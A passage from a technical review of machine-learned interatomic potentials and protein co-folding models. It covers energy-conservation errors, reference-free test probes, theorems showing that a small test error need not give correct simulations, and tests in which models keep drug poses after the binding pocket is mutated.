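where vᵢ is the velocity of atom i. A force error therefore adds energy when it points along the motion, removes energy when it points against it, and does nothing when it points sideways.

In *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect against DFT. They simulated 474 atoms where lithium metal meets a battery electrolyte. Two runs started from the same structure with the same kinetic energy but different directions of motion. After 0.25 fs, the largest force error on any atom was 11.6% higher in one run than in the other, but the errors in that run had done 36.1% less work. In another run, the atom with the largest error contributed only about 1% of the total work after 1 fs.

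When the model's forces and the true forces are both conservative, the difference between them is conservative too. Any energy this error adds as the atoms move away is removed when they return to where they started, as in the strong-pull model. The error therefore can't cause the endless heating seen in the swirl model, though it could still change how easily atoms cross an energy barrier.

Kang and colleagues predicted the work to within 5% at all 24 planned checks in the first femtosecond. By 4 femtoseconds, the actual work exceeded their predictions by 18% to 71%. The method explains how an error first affects a simulation but cannot yet predict its effect over a million steps.

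### Where direct forces are worth using

Direct-force models can work well for tasks that do not involve long simulations. One benchmark measures how well models identify the stable crystals in a set of proposed ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores are higher for models that find many of the stable crystals with few false alarms. The direct-force model eqV2 scored 0.815, close behind eSEN's 0.831 and ahead of the nine other models trained on the same data. But its thermal conductivity error was 1.68, about five times eSEN's 0.34.

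Changing the procedure can sometimes reduce these errors. To find vibration frequencies, a program moves atoms slightly and records how the forces change. With movements of 0.01 Å, eqV2's average error for the highest frequency was 280 K (the benchmark expresses frequencies as temperatures). With movements of 0.2 Å, which average out some of the roughness, the error fell to 58 K. However, the larger movement matches the definition of a vibration less closely, and eSEN's error was still lower, at 21 K.

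Predicting forces directly also shortens training. Fu and colleagues first trained eSEN to output forces directly, then removed that output and continued training with forces derived from the energy. This took 40% less time than training with energy-derived forces from the start, and gave a lower validation error.

A simulation can combine the two kinds of force. Bigi and colleagues trained a version of PET that provides both, then ran simulations that used direct forces at most steps and applied a correction from the conservative forces every eighth step. If a conservative evaluation takes twice as long as a direct one, each step should take 12.5% longer on average than with direct forces alone. The measured slowdown was about 20%, and the results were essentially indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation. If a suitable hybrid model exists, there is therefore little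 reason to run a long simulation on direct forces alone.

### Fourteen tests with exact answers

Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, extend the idea of an energy conservation test to other properties. They use fourteen tests, which they call probes, and none of them needs a DFT calculation. Each probe checks something that must hold exactly for the true energy function of any material. The probes fall into four families:

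- *Symmetry and invariance*: for example, turning a molecule must not change its energy.
- *Self-consistency*: the energy, the forces and the stress (the response to deforming a crystal) must all fit one energy function.
- *Statistical equilibrium*: in a simulation at constant temperature, the sizes of the atoms' vibrations must match the stiffness of their bonds.
- *Regularity*: the energy must change smoothly as a bond stretches, without spurious jumps or dips.

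The rotation probe applies eight random rotations to a cluster of 13 atoms and checks that the energy stays the same and the forces rotate with the cluster. The reciprocity probe shifts one atomic coordinate slightly and records the change in force along another, then swaps the coordinates and compares the two changes. The reciprocity probe revealed the flaw in the swirl model.

The three-atom probe looks for interactions that fail to fade with distance. It calculates

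ΔE₃ = E(all three atoms) − ΣE(pairs) + ΣE(single atoms),

the part of the energy that exists only because all three atoms are present. As one atom moves away, to as far as 12 Å, this quantity must fall steadily to zero. The settled-cluster probe lets a cluster relax into the model's own lowest-energy shape, then checks that shifting or turning the whole cluster produces no forces and that every other small distortion meets resistance.

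Each probe converts its deviation d into a score,

S = exp(−d/λ),

where λ is a fixed tolerance. A perfect result scores 1, a deviation equal to λ scores 0.37, and one three times as large scores 0.05. The reciprocity probe has a tolerance of 0.02 eV/Å². In those units, the swirl model's two responses differ by 0.02, so it would score 0.37. The overall score is the geometric mean of the probe scores, which lets one very low score pull down the total.

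### How to read the scores of 64 models

The researchers applied the probes to 64 pretrained models, using small structures made from ten chemical elements. All 64 reportedly have small errors on held-out data, but their overall scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.95. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Rotation | Three atoms | Reciprocity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
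| eSEN-30M-OAM | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| ORB-v3, conservative | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| PET-OAM-XL | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| ORB-v3, direct | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The two ORB-v3 models share most of their network, so comparing them isolates the effect of direct forces fairly well. Direct-force models generally failed all four probes that compare forces or stresses with an energy function, which is more convincing than a single failure. They passed a self-consistency probe that runs a simulation forwards and then backwards. Hänseroth and Dreßler explain that a simulation with non-conservative forces can also retrace its path, so this probe detects faults other than non-conservative forces.

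The overall score is harder to interpret because it depends on the chosen tolerances. The force tolerance for rotation is only 1 meV/Å. A model whose forces changed by 5 meV/Å on rotation would score at most 0.007, although that change is about a ninth of eSEN's ordinary force error on crystals. Bigi and colleagues cite evidence that such rotation errors have a negligible or easily controlled effect on simulations.

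The geometric mean then magnifies the failure. Hänseroth and Dreßler raise any probe score below 10⁻¹² to that value. A model with thirteen perfect scores and one at this floor would get (10⁻¹²)^(1/14) = 0.14 overall. PET-OAM-XL has a near-perfect reciprocity score, but its failure on rotation puts it close to the direct-force models. With an ordinary average, it would have scored 0.75. Part of the hundredfold range in overall scores therefore comes from the scoring method.

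Numerical precision also affects the scores. The conservative ORB-v3 derives its forces from an energy, so its reciprocity score of 0.42 probably reflects limited precision or a rough energy surface. The 14 models that can calculate with about 16 significant digits had a median overall score of 0.91, while the other 50, limited to about seven digits, had a median of 0.71. All 14 belong to two model families, so the study cannot separate the effect of precision from that of design.

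Hänseroth and Dreßler stress that a high score is necessary but not sufficient. The Lennard-Jones potential, a simple textbook formula for the attraction and repulsion between two atoms, scored 0.99 on the same probes, although it describes real materials poorly. The ranking also disagrees with one measure of practical accuracy. In the eSEN study, eSEN-30M-OAM had a lower thermal conductivity error than MACE-MPA-0 (0.17 against 0.41), but it ranks below MACE-MPA-0 in the table. The individual probes are more informative here. eSEN-30M-OAM came first among the 64 models on the settled-cluster probe, which tests the curvature that vibrations depend on.

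### Better errors after fine-tuning, then a failed simulation

Hänseroth and Dreßler also followed one model through fine-tuning, in which a developer continues to train a general model on a small specialised data set. They started from a small version of MACE-MP-0 and used 572 DFT calculations of a sulfur atom jumping into a vacant site in molybdenum disulfide. They fine-tuned it in three ways:

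- The naive method adjusted all the model's weights.
- LoRA froze the original weights and trained small additions to them.
- The replay method also kept training on some of the original general data.

All three fine-tuned models reproduced the energy barrier for the jump far better than the original model. The researchers then tested the models on a crystal of sulfur rings that was not in the fine-tuning data. They measured the force error on ten structures and ran a 10,000-step simulation at 300 K.

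| Model | Force error, fine-tuning material (eV/Å) | Overall probe score | Force error, sulfur crystal (eV/Å) | Simulation of sulfur crystal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.252 | 0.91 | 0.175 | Completed |
| Naive | 0.055 | 0.04 | 0.501 | Failed at step 140 |
| LoRA | 0.060 | 0.88 | 0.791 | Completed |
| Replay | 0.151 | 0.99 | 0.578 | Completed |

The naive model had the lowest force error on the material it was fine-tuned for, but its simulation of the sulfur crystal reached 1,960 K within 100 steps and then produced non-finite coordinates. Testing force errors on the sulfur crystal would not have identified the problem either, because the naive model had the lowest error of the three fine-tuned models there too.

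The network's forces still derived from an energy, and it passed the reciprocity and rotation probes, because its design guarantees these properties. It failed on properties outside that guarantee. Its three-atom energy no longer faded with distance, and it scored only 0.02 on the settled-cluster probe, probably because some distortions of the cluster met almost no resistance or even grew on their own. The 572 training examples had not constrained these parts of the energy function, and the naive method had let them change freely.

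The evidence that the probes can predict a failed simulation is limited, since it comes from four related models and one crystal. It also doesn't show that the naive model would fail in molybdenum disulfide, the material it was meant for. A model can also complete its simulation despite a low score on one probe, as the LoRA model did after scoring only 0.20 for smoothness. Still, the full set of probes took 76 seconds for the naive model, so a developer could easily run it after each stage of fine-tuning, as Hänseroth and Dreßler recommend.

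## Forces between atoms: a proof that small average error is not enough

*On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (Ananth and Yue, 2026) proves that a smooth, energy-conserving model can match its training data exactly, have a tiny average error on new structures, and still produce a simulation that hardly overlaps with the correct one. Such a failure need not come from the network's design or a shortage of training data, which are the obvious explanations.

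### What a simulation should sample

At a fixed temperature, atoms keep moving between configurations, the possible arrangements of all their positions. The Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of each configuration x:

p(x) = e^(−V(x)/kT) / Z,

where V is the energy, T the temperature, k Boltzmann's constant and Z the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The thermal energy kT is about 0.026 eV at room temperature. Raising a configuration's energy by 1 kT makes it 2.7 times less likely, and raising it by 20 kT makes it about 500 million times less likely. A long simulation with the right forces visits configurations in these proportions, and chemists calculate a material's properties by averaging over them.

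A learned energy V̂ has its own Boltzmann distribution. Ananth and Yue compare it with the true one using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of configurations. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Training minimises the average of

(V̂ − V)² + λ‖F̂ − F‖²

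over the true distribution, where F and F̂ are the true and learned forces and λ sets how much the forces count. Configurations that the atoms rarely visit contribute almost nothing to this average. The simulation, however, follows the learned distribution, in which the energy error sits inside an exponential.

### A region the test set will probably miss

Suppose a model's learned energy is exactly right except in one region, where it is 20 kT too low. If that region has a true probability of one in a million, the RMS energy error is √(10⁻⁶ × 20²) = 0.02 kT, which looks excellent.

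The learned distribution multiplies the region's weight by e²⁰, or 485 million, which raises it to 485, compared with 1 for everything else. The region therefore holds 485/486 = 99.8% of the learned probability. About 99% of test sets of 10,000 independent configurations contain no point from the region, and on those the measured error is zero.

If the energy were 20 kT too high instead, the RMS error would be the same, because squaring the errors removes their sign. But the learned distribution would be almost perfect, leaving out only a region where the atoms spend a millionth of their time.

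The mismatch can get worse as the system grows. In the next table, doubling the system's size squares the region's probability and doubles the energy error there.

| System | True probability of the region | Energy error there | RMS error | Time the model spends elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10⁻⁶ | 20 kT | 0.02 kT | 0.2% |
| Twice as large | 10⁻¹² | 40 kT | 0.00004 kT | 0.0004% |
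| Three times as large | 10⁻¹⁸ | 60 kT | 0.00000006 kT | 0.0000009% |

### Trapped next to a training configuration

Ananth and Yue prove that two kinds of failure are possible. In kinetic trapping, the learned distribution is correct but the simulation takes far too long to explore it. They demonstrate this with a harmonic crystal, in which springs hold the atoms near their resting positions. In the simplest version, and in suitable units, the energy is

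V(x) = ½‖x − μ‖²,

where μ contains the resting positions. With N atoms there are d = 3N coordinates. This energy has a single minimum and no barriers, so a simulation with the true forces settles quickly.

The simulation uses Langevin dynamics, which adds friction and random kicks to Newton's second law to hold the temperature steady. For a training set whose size grows no faster than some power of d, the theorem says that a smooth learned energy almost always exists with these properties:

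- Its energy and forces are exactly right at every training configuration.
- Its average energy and force errors over the true distribution are at most e^(−cd).
- If the simulation starts from a training configuration, its total variation distance from the true distribution is at least 1 − e^(−cd) at any given time up to e^(cd).

Here c stands for a positive constant, which can differ from line to line, and the results hold once d is large enough.

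The construction relies on the empty space between configurations in high dimensions. Nearly all configurations lie at a distance of about √d from μ, and two random ones are about √(2d) apart, so even a large sample contains no close neighbours. Ananth and Yue draw a ball of radius 0.16√d around each training configuration and leave the energy outside the balls unchanged. Inside each ball they put a much stiffer spring, adjusting its centre and base energy so that the energy and force at the training configuration are exactly right. Near the edge, the false energy blends smoothly into the true one, leaving a high rim.

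A new configuration almost never falls inside a ball. For 1,000 atoms and a million training configurations, the chance is below one in 10⁵⁹ by the bound in the proof. A simulation that starts inside a ball can leave only if its coordinates together move unusually far from the centre, which becomes exponentially less likely as the number of coordinates grows.

Starting elsewhere would avoid these traps. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Langevin Dynamics to Score Function Error*, had proved a similar result for simpler dynamics without inertia, and they advise starting from fresh samples not used in training.

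### A wrong equilibrium

In the other failure, equilibrium mismatch, the learned distribution is wrong, so neither a better starting point nor a longer run can help. The theorem covers a much wider class of energy functions than the harmonic crystal. It mainly requires that the energy confines the atoms and that nearly all of the probability lies within a distance proportional to √d of some centre.

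Ananth and Yue subtract a smooth well from the true energy, just outside the region where the atoms normally stay. If the core of the well has a true probability of at least e^(−ad), a depth of (a + b)d in units of kT makes the core about e^(bd) times as probable as everything else combined, by the same arithmetic as in the table above. The well is about √d wide, which keeps its curvature from growing with the system, and its depth is only a few kT per atom.

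The average errors are again at most e^(−cd), but the total variation distance between the learned and true distributions is at least 1 − e^(−cd). From any reasonable start, the simulation eventually reaches the learned distribution rather than the true one.

Outside the well the learned forces are exactly right, so a simulation that starts from an ordinary structure is correct until it enters the well. In a large system, this could take longer than anyone would ever simulate. In practice, the bigger concern is regions like the one-in-a-million region, which is rare enough for a test set to miss but common enough for a simulation of many millions of steps to reach.

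Total variation distance is also a very strict measure for large systems. If every spring in a harmonic crystal with a million coordinates were 1% too soft, the distance would exceed 0.99, even though each atom would move only about 0.5% too far. The model with the false well, however, does predict a different structure, because its atoms end up displaced by an average distance that does not shrink as the system grows.

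### What conservative forces, locality and symmetry prevent

The models in both proofs have conservative forces, which rule out the endless heating seen in the swirl model. If the energy also confines the atoms, an equilibrium exists, but it may be the wrong one or take exponentially long to reach. Smoothness doesn't prevent these failures either, since both models are smooth and have bounded curvature.

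Most potentials are also local, meaning they sum a contribution from each atom that depends only on its surroundings. They are symmetric too, so rotating the whole material or swapping identical atoms leaves the energy unchanged. Ananth and Yue show that equilibrium mismatch can still occur under both restrictions, given some further assumptions. The main one is that the model can identify a rival structure, such as a different crystal form, from the surroundings of individual atoms.

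Suppose a rival crystal form has a free energy 0.01 kT per atom higher than the correct form, and the model underestimates the rival form's energy by 0.02 kT per atom. With 100 atoms, the model predicts the rival form 73% of the time, while the real material would adopt it 27% of the time. With 10,000 atoms, the model predicts the rival form almost always, while the real material would almost never adopt it. The error per atom is the same at both sizes, so validating the model on a small sample of the material does not show that a large simulation will be right.

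Locality may still make such a fault easier to detect. The average error vanishes as the system grows in the unrestricted construction, whereas in the local one the bound on the error per atom depends on how many neighbours each atom's contribution takes into account and does not shrink with system size.

### A bound on the energy everywhere

The guarantee returns if the energy error is limited everywhere, including where the atoms hardly ever go. If |V̂ − V| ≤ δ for every configuration, then

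total variation distance ≤ 1 − e^(−2δ/kT).

With δ = 0.05 kT, the distance is at most 0.095. If simulations with the true forces settle quickly, meaning they satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, and the learned energy has bounded curvature, this limit ensures that the learned simulation also approaches its equilibrium exponentially fast. *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching* (2022) explains that, for the simpler dynamics without inertia, the inequality is equivalent to exponentially fast convergence.

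A weaker condition is enough for the equilibrium alone. The learned energy must never fall more than δ below the true energy anywhere, and it must not exceed the true energy by more than δ′ on a set of configurations with a true probability of at least 1 − η. Then

total variation distance ≤ 1 − e^(−(δ+δ′)/kT) + η.

This condition allows large errors in rare regions as long as the learned energy there is too high, as in the harmless version of the two-region example. It does not prevent trapping. In the model with a false spring around each training configuration, the learned energy is never below the true one, so the condition holds with δ = 0, but the simulation still gets stuck.

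Both limits apply to the total energy. For 1,000 atoms at room temperature, δ = 0.05 kT allows an error of about 0.001 meV per atom, whereas developers usually accept an error of about 1 meV. Nobody could check every configuration, so the theorem's practical value is in showing which errors to prevent. Ananth and Yue suggest adding the network's output to a simple baseline energy that rises steeply in unfamiliar regions. Some recent potentials already include a repulsion between atoms that come very close, but a false well can occur even when no atoms are that close together.

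### Two small experiments

Ananth and Yue first built a trap by hand in a simulated crystal of 32 aluminium atoms, using false springs four times as stiff as the true ones. A simulation that started in the trap stayed there. The atoms' mean squared displacement was a quarter of the correct value, and they vibrated at 12.5 THz instead of 6.25. The heat capacity was still right, at 3.03 k per atom against a theoretical 3.00. Checking it alone would not have revealed the error, because the heat capacity of a classical harmonic crystal doesn't depend on spring stiffness.

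In the other experiment, Ananth and Yue trained networks with no built-in locality or symmetry on a harmonic model of solid argon at 30 K. They used 625 training configurations per atom, started the simulations from fresh samples of the true distribution and ran them for 25 nanoseconds. They also tried two baselines, a uniform spring and a wall that rises only outside the range of the training data. The table gives the mean squared displacement as a multiple of the correct value.

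| Atoms | Network alone | With spring baseline | With wall baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 112 | 8.90 | 3.30 | 1.01 |
| 128 | 641 | 2.25 | 1.02 |

The force error on held-out configurations stayed small at every size. With 128 atoms, the simulations left the crystal's normal range for all four networks trained without a baseline, and increasing the training set from 80,000 to 500,000 configurations hardly helped. The wall's success suggests that the problem lay in regions without training data.

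This is still weak evidence about the potentials chemists use, which nearly always have some locality or symmetry built in. It also does not confirm the equilibrium theorem, since an unconstrained network may have no equilibrium.

### From possible failures to real models

The theorems are worst-case results. They show that these failures can occur even when training loss and test error are low, but not that training produces them. Ananth and Yue say that their results do not imply that any particular model fails. Many energies have a low loss, and which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias. A network would need a strange inductive bias to learn an energy with a steep crater around every training configuration.

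Severe overfitting may have a similar effect. Cao and colleagues deliberately overfitted a network to 1,000 samples from a bell-shaped distribution with 50 coordinates, repeating each sample ten times. Simulations started from the training samples gave clearly worse results than those started from fresh ones. The gap was smaller with a two-peaked distribution.

Trained potentials do produce false minima. In *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Liu, Wang and Shen (2026) took ten selected minima from learned energy surfaces and relaxed the structures further using DFT. Nine of them returned to a basin of the reference surface, so they were not separate stable structures. Three well-known potentials (MACE, CHGNet and M3GNet) shared the underlying errors, so agreement between models is poor evidence that a minimum is real.

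A false minimum does little harm if it is small enough. Hellyar, Salzbrenner and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead*, found signs of holes in a learned energy surface, where some atoms sat only 1.3 to 1.7 Å apart. Simulations designed to explore the whole range of configurations never reached these holes, so the team concluded that the holes occupy too little volume to matter. In the two-region example, if the model's energy were 20 kT too low in a region with a true probability of 10⁻¹², a simulation would spend only 0.05% of its time there.

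Tzivrailis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Regularization of Machine Learning Potentials*, call false minima a statistical inevitability because the share of configurations that a training set covers shrinks exponentially with the number of atoms. Such sparse coverage leaves room for false minima, but it doesn't prove that a given network will have them. Their own ethanol model had false minima, and its simulations drifted into them.

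Their remedy is to run the model, collect the configurations it visits, and train it to assign them higher energies and the training data lower ones. This pushes the model towards the one-sided condition but doesn't guarantee it. The energy error on held-out data rose from 0.01 to 0.03 kcal/mol and the force error nearly doubled, so an engineer choosing by test error would have kept the original model. But the retrained model's simulations stayed among realistic structures, and its barrier to rotating one end of the molecule was slightly above the correct 3.1 kcal/mol, compared with 2.2 in the original. Fixed walls on bond lengths and angles were less reliable here than the wall was for argon, since some simulations still escaped.

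Other researchers are more optimistic. *A Theoretical Case Study of the Generalisation of Machine-learned Potentials* (Wang, Patel and Ortner, 2023) shows that for one kind of crystal defect, the accuracy of a simulation follows from the size of the training structures, the type of training data and the accuracy of the fit, so guarantees are possible for restricted problems. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that accurate models without built-in constraints "can be applied with confidence", partly because simple corrections during use can restore the physical symmetries. A worst-case theorem cannot refute this, but a model that is accurate on the materials tested so far could still have a false well elsewhere.

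### Which other models face the same problem

Any model can have a low average error on typical data and still be wrong in rare conditions. If the model only makes separate predictions, the damage is limited, because an error that affects one case in a million makes one forecast in a million wrong, as long as conditions stay the same.

A simulation removes this protection, because the model's errors can make it spend most of its time in a region that would otherwise be rare. Tzivrailis and colleagues see the same problem in language models, which build on text they have already generated, and in control programs that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. A heating controller that searches many plans for the cheapest could also select for errors, since it favours plans whose cost the model underestimates.

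Other learned simulations can also get long-run statistics wrong. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy found that networks with a small test error can fail to reproduce the long-term averages of chaotic systems (*When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, 2024). Results improved when training also included the Jacobian, which describes how a small change in the current state affects what happens next.

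The exponential amplification and the trapping depend on a long simulation that follows a single learned energy. By contrast, in diffusion models, which generate samples by removing noise in stages, sampling error grows only in proportion to average training error, according to earlier proofs that Cao and colleagues cite. But that average covers every noise level in the process, whereas a potential's force error is averaged only over configurations from the final distribution.

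## Protein structure models that keep a drug in place after its binding site is removed

Drug designers use diffusion models to predict how a small molecule, called a ligand, sits in a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a compact shape. Residues share the same backbone and differ in their side chains. Many drugs work by occupying a pocket in the protein and blocking the molecule that normally binds there. The ligand's position and shape in the pocket are called its pose.

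Older docking programs usually start from a known protein shape and search for the pose with the best estimated energy. Co-folding models predict the shape and the pose together, from the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, first collects the sequences of related proteins and lines up their matching residues in a multiple sequence alignment. One part of the network uses the alignment to predict which residues lie close together. A diffusion stage then moves the atoms from random positions into a structure, and no step calculates a physical force or energy.

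### How close a pose has to be

The usual score for a predicted ligand pose is its RMSD (root mean squared deviation). Researchers line up the predicted protein with the measured one, then take the root mean square of the distances between each ligand atom's predicted and measured positions. A pose usually counts as correct if its RMSD is below 2 Å, which is slightly longer than a carbon–carbon bond. On a benchmark called PoseBusters, AlphaFold 3 got about 81% of poses right without being told where the pocket was, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. With the pocket given, it got 93% right, compared with about 60% for AutoDock Vina, a physics-based docking program.

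This score measures only atom positions, so it can miss errors in the ligand's contacts with the protein. If five atoms in a 30-atom ligand were each 4 Å out of place and the rest were perfect, the RMSD would still be only 1.6 Å, yet those five might include the group that holds the ligand in the pocket. *Teaching diffusion models physics* (2026) therefore also counts how many predicted poses are physically valid and reproduce at least half, or three-quarters, of the measured contacts. But a model could still meet these standards by reproducing memorized positions of similar ligands in similar proteins.

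### Emptying, filling and reversing a pocket

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, ran intervention tests on four co-folding models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their main example was ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, bound to the enzyme CDK2. Positively charged side chains in the binding pocket attract ATP's negatively charged phosphate groups. Hydrogen bonds also help hold ATP in place, and the pocket has to leave enough room for it.

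The researchers picked the 11 residues whose side chains came within 3.5 Å of ATP and replaced them all in three ways:

- *Removal*: every residue became glycine, whose side chain is a single hydrogen atom.
- *Packing*: every residue became phenylalanine, which has a bulky, water-repelling ring.
- *Inversion*: every residue became one with very different volume and polarity. For example, positively charged lysine became glycine, and small, negatively charged aspartate became bulky tryptophan.

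They also altered the ligands. They replaced ATP's phosphates with one to three positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. For another protein, glucose dehydrogenase, they added methyl groups to its ligand, glucose, one at a time. Each one takes up space and replaces a hydrogen atom that glucose could use for a hydrogen bond.

To find out what physics predicts, Masters and colleagues ran molecular dynamics simulations with an added bias that helps the ligand enter and leave the pocket. From these they calculated how often the ligand would be within 2 Å of its original pose.

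| System | Time in original pose (simulation) | Co-folding predictions |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2 with ATP, unaltered | 61% | All four close to the measured pose |
| Pocket removed | 42% | All four kept the same binding mode |
| Pocket packed | 0% | Two kept ATP fully inside, two shifted it partly |
| Pocket inverted | 0% | All four kept ATP in the original site |
| ATP with three positive groups | 0% | Two moved it partly, two barely at all |
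| Glucose, unaltered | 91% | All four in the right site, two with the ring rotated |
| Glucose with one methyl group | 81% | Three barely changed, Chai-1 moved it out |

AlphaFold 3 predicted the most accurate pose for unaltered CDK2, with an RMSD of 0.2 Å. RoseTTAFold All-Atom predicted the least accurate, at 2.2 Å, and its RMSD improved slightly to 2.0 Å after the pocket was removed.

The removal result is weaker evidence against the models than it first appears. In the simulations, ATP still spent 42% of its time in the original pose, because it kept several contacts with the protein's backbone and nothing blocked its way in. A model that keeps the pose may therefore predict the correct position, though its confidence should be lower. The models' predictions in the packing and inversion tests are much harder to defend, because the simulations found no binding at all.

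The ligand tests gave more mixed results. Masters and colleagues credit Chai-1 with responding to the first methyl group as expected, but in their own simulations the sugar stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two, so Chai-1's response to the first was probably too strong. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved the sugar out gradually as the number of methyl groups rose, while Boltz-1 left even the fully methylated sugar near its original site.

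AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of the positively charged ATP out of the pocket but left its adenine ring in place. This placement could be correct, because the simulations counted a molecule as bound only if all of it, including the charged groups, was close to the original pose. The predictions of RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 hardly changed in response to the charge.

### From one enzyme to 285 complexes

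CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the pocket tests on the enzyme MEK1 with an inhibitor, a structure the models had not been trained on. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 predicted nearly the same pose for the inhibitor after every alteration. RoseTTAFold All-Atom never predicted a good pose, even for the unaltered protein.

However, MEK1 was still somewhat familiar. Its closest training example scored 46 out of 100 on the similarity scale from Runs N' Poses, a benchmark by Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*. The scale multiplies the overlap between two pockets by the overlap between the ligands' poses. Even at scores of 30 to 40, the closest training example shares on average over 60% of the protein's sequence and 80% of its pocket. The removal test was also milder for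 MEK1, because two of the seven altered residues were alanine, whose side chain has only one carbon atom.

Masters and colleagues then tested only AlphaFold 3, applying the three pocket alterations to 285 complexes from a standard docking data set. After each alteration, more than half of the poses it had predicted correctly stayed within 2 Å of the original. They found no protein family or chemical property that explained which poses stayed. The number of related training examples did not explain it either, which counts against the simplest version of the idea that the model memorises.

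These 285 complexes had no simulations to show how many ligands should have left. The CDK2 results suggest that some would stay after the binding site is removed, but few would stay in a packed pocket.

### Overlapping atoms and high confidence

Several of the packed and inverted structures contained overlapping atoms, so they can't be correct, whatever the true pose is. PoseBusters also provides validity checks, one of which requires each pair of protein and ligand atoms to be further apart than 0.75 times the sum of their van der Waals radii. That sum is the distance at which the two atoms begin to repel each other strongly. For two carbon atoms, with radii of about 1.7 Å each, the limit is about 2.5 Å.

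Overlaps are common even in unaltered complexes. Škrinjar and colleagues found that 23.4% of predictions for natural complexes failed this distance check, and 16% gave the ligand the wrong handedness, which makes it a different molecule. The checks are imperfect, since *Teaching diffusion models physics* reports that 12.5% of the measured complexes in its training data failed at least one of them.

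A co-folding model also estimates its own accuracy on a 100-point scale, where scores above 70 usually indicate high confidence. In tests by Masters and colleagues, these scores did little to identify ligands that were wrongly kept in place after the binding site was altered. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold 3 placed 78% of ligands within 2 Å of the measured pose before the alterations and 42% to 52% afterward. The share of poses that stayed in place was similar at other confidence levels.

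### Mutating up to 70% of a protein

The protein's predicted overall shape is just as resistant to change. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) tested this by mutating 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the residues in 200 proteins. The replacements were chosen to be disruptive, such as a large polar residue for a small water-repelling one, and were concentrated near the middle of the sequence, which is more likely to form the protein's core.

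They compared each new prediction with AlphaFold 3's prediction for the unmutated protein, using the TM-score:

TM = (1/L) Σ 1 / [1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²],

where L is the number of residues, dᵢ is the distance between the two positions of residue i, and d₀ is a length that depends on the protein's size. Identical structures score 1, and a score of at least 0.5 usually means the same overall fold. With 40% of residues mutated, single-chain proteins still had the same fold on average. Deleting 10% of the residues also left most of their folds intact.

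In AlphaFold 3's predictions, mutations changed the local arrangement of atoms sooner than the overall fold. With 20% of residues mutated, about half of the predicted contact surfaces between protein chains no longer matched the originals.

The model's confidence fell slowly as more residues were mutated. The average ranking score, which runs up to 1, was 0.73 with 5% of residues mutated and 0.62 with 20%, still above the usual threshold of 0.6 for high confidence. The score fell below that threshold only at 40%.

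Feldman and colleagues also found that confidence was higher when the training data contained a protein with a similar structure (a correlation of 0.39). They take this as a sign that confidence partly measures familiarity. This may be reasonable, because a model that is more accurate on familiar structures should be more confident about them. The slow fall in confidence after severe mutations is more worrying.

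### What related proteins contribute

ESMFold, another structure predictor, does not use a sequence alignment. In the same mutation tests, its predictions changed sharply as the share of mutated residues rose from 20% to 40%. In one protein with 40% of its residues mutated, the TM-score was 0.75 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.29 for ESMFold. ESMFold is less accurate on natural proteins, so choosing by test accuracy would favour AlphaFold 3, which responds less to mutations. However, nobody has checked whether ESMFold's altered structures are correct.

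In *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) tested AlphaFold 3's use of the alignment on 400 single-chain proteins released after the model's training data ended. Removing the alignment lowered the average TM-score against the measured structures from 0.94 to 0.54. The drop was severe even for proteins with close relatives in the training data, so AlphaFold 3 was not simply recalling a structure from the sequence.

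A few related sequences were enough to restore most of the accuracy. With five relatives that shared 30% to 60% of the protein's sequence, predictions had an average TM-score of 0.88 against those made with the full alignment, and with ten the average was 0.92. Unrelated sequences and relatives that shared over 80% of the sequence barely helped. A residue that stays the same in distant relatives is probably essential to the fold, whereas close relatives may share a residue only because they have had little time to change.

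The researchers also compared the network's internal values before and after mutation. The values barely changed while the network processed the alignment. They changed later, in the part that works out how residues are arranged relative to each other, but the change was substantial only when more than 40% of residues were mutated.

This helps explain why the predicted fold changes so little when residues are mutated. A protein with 40% of its residues replaced still shares 60% of its sequence with the original, so a database search finds many of the same relatives, which indicate the original fold. Masters and colleagues propose the same explanation for the binding sites. Their 11 mutations changed only about 4% of CDK2, so the alignment would have been almost identical. But Feldman and Skolnick studied proteins without ligands, so their experiments do not confirm that this explanation holds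 for ligand poses.

For natural proteins, predictions based on related proteins usually work, because evolution has removed most mutations that would destroy the fold or an important binding site. The rules "proteins in this family bind ATP here" and "these side chains hold ATP here" therefore give the same predictions. As with the two wind sensors, only an unnatural example can distinguish the two rules.

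### Is there a right answer for a broken protein?

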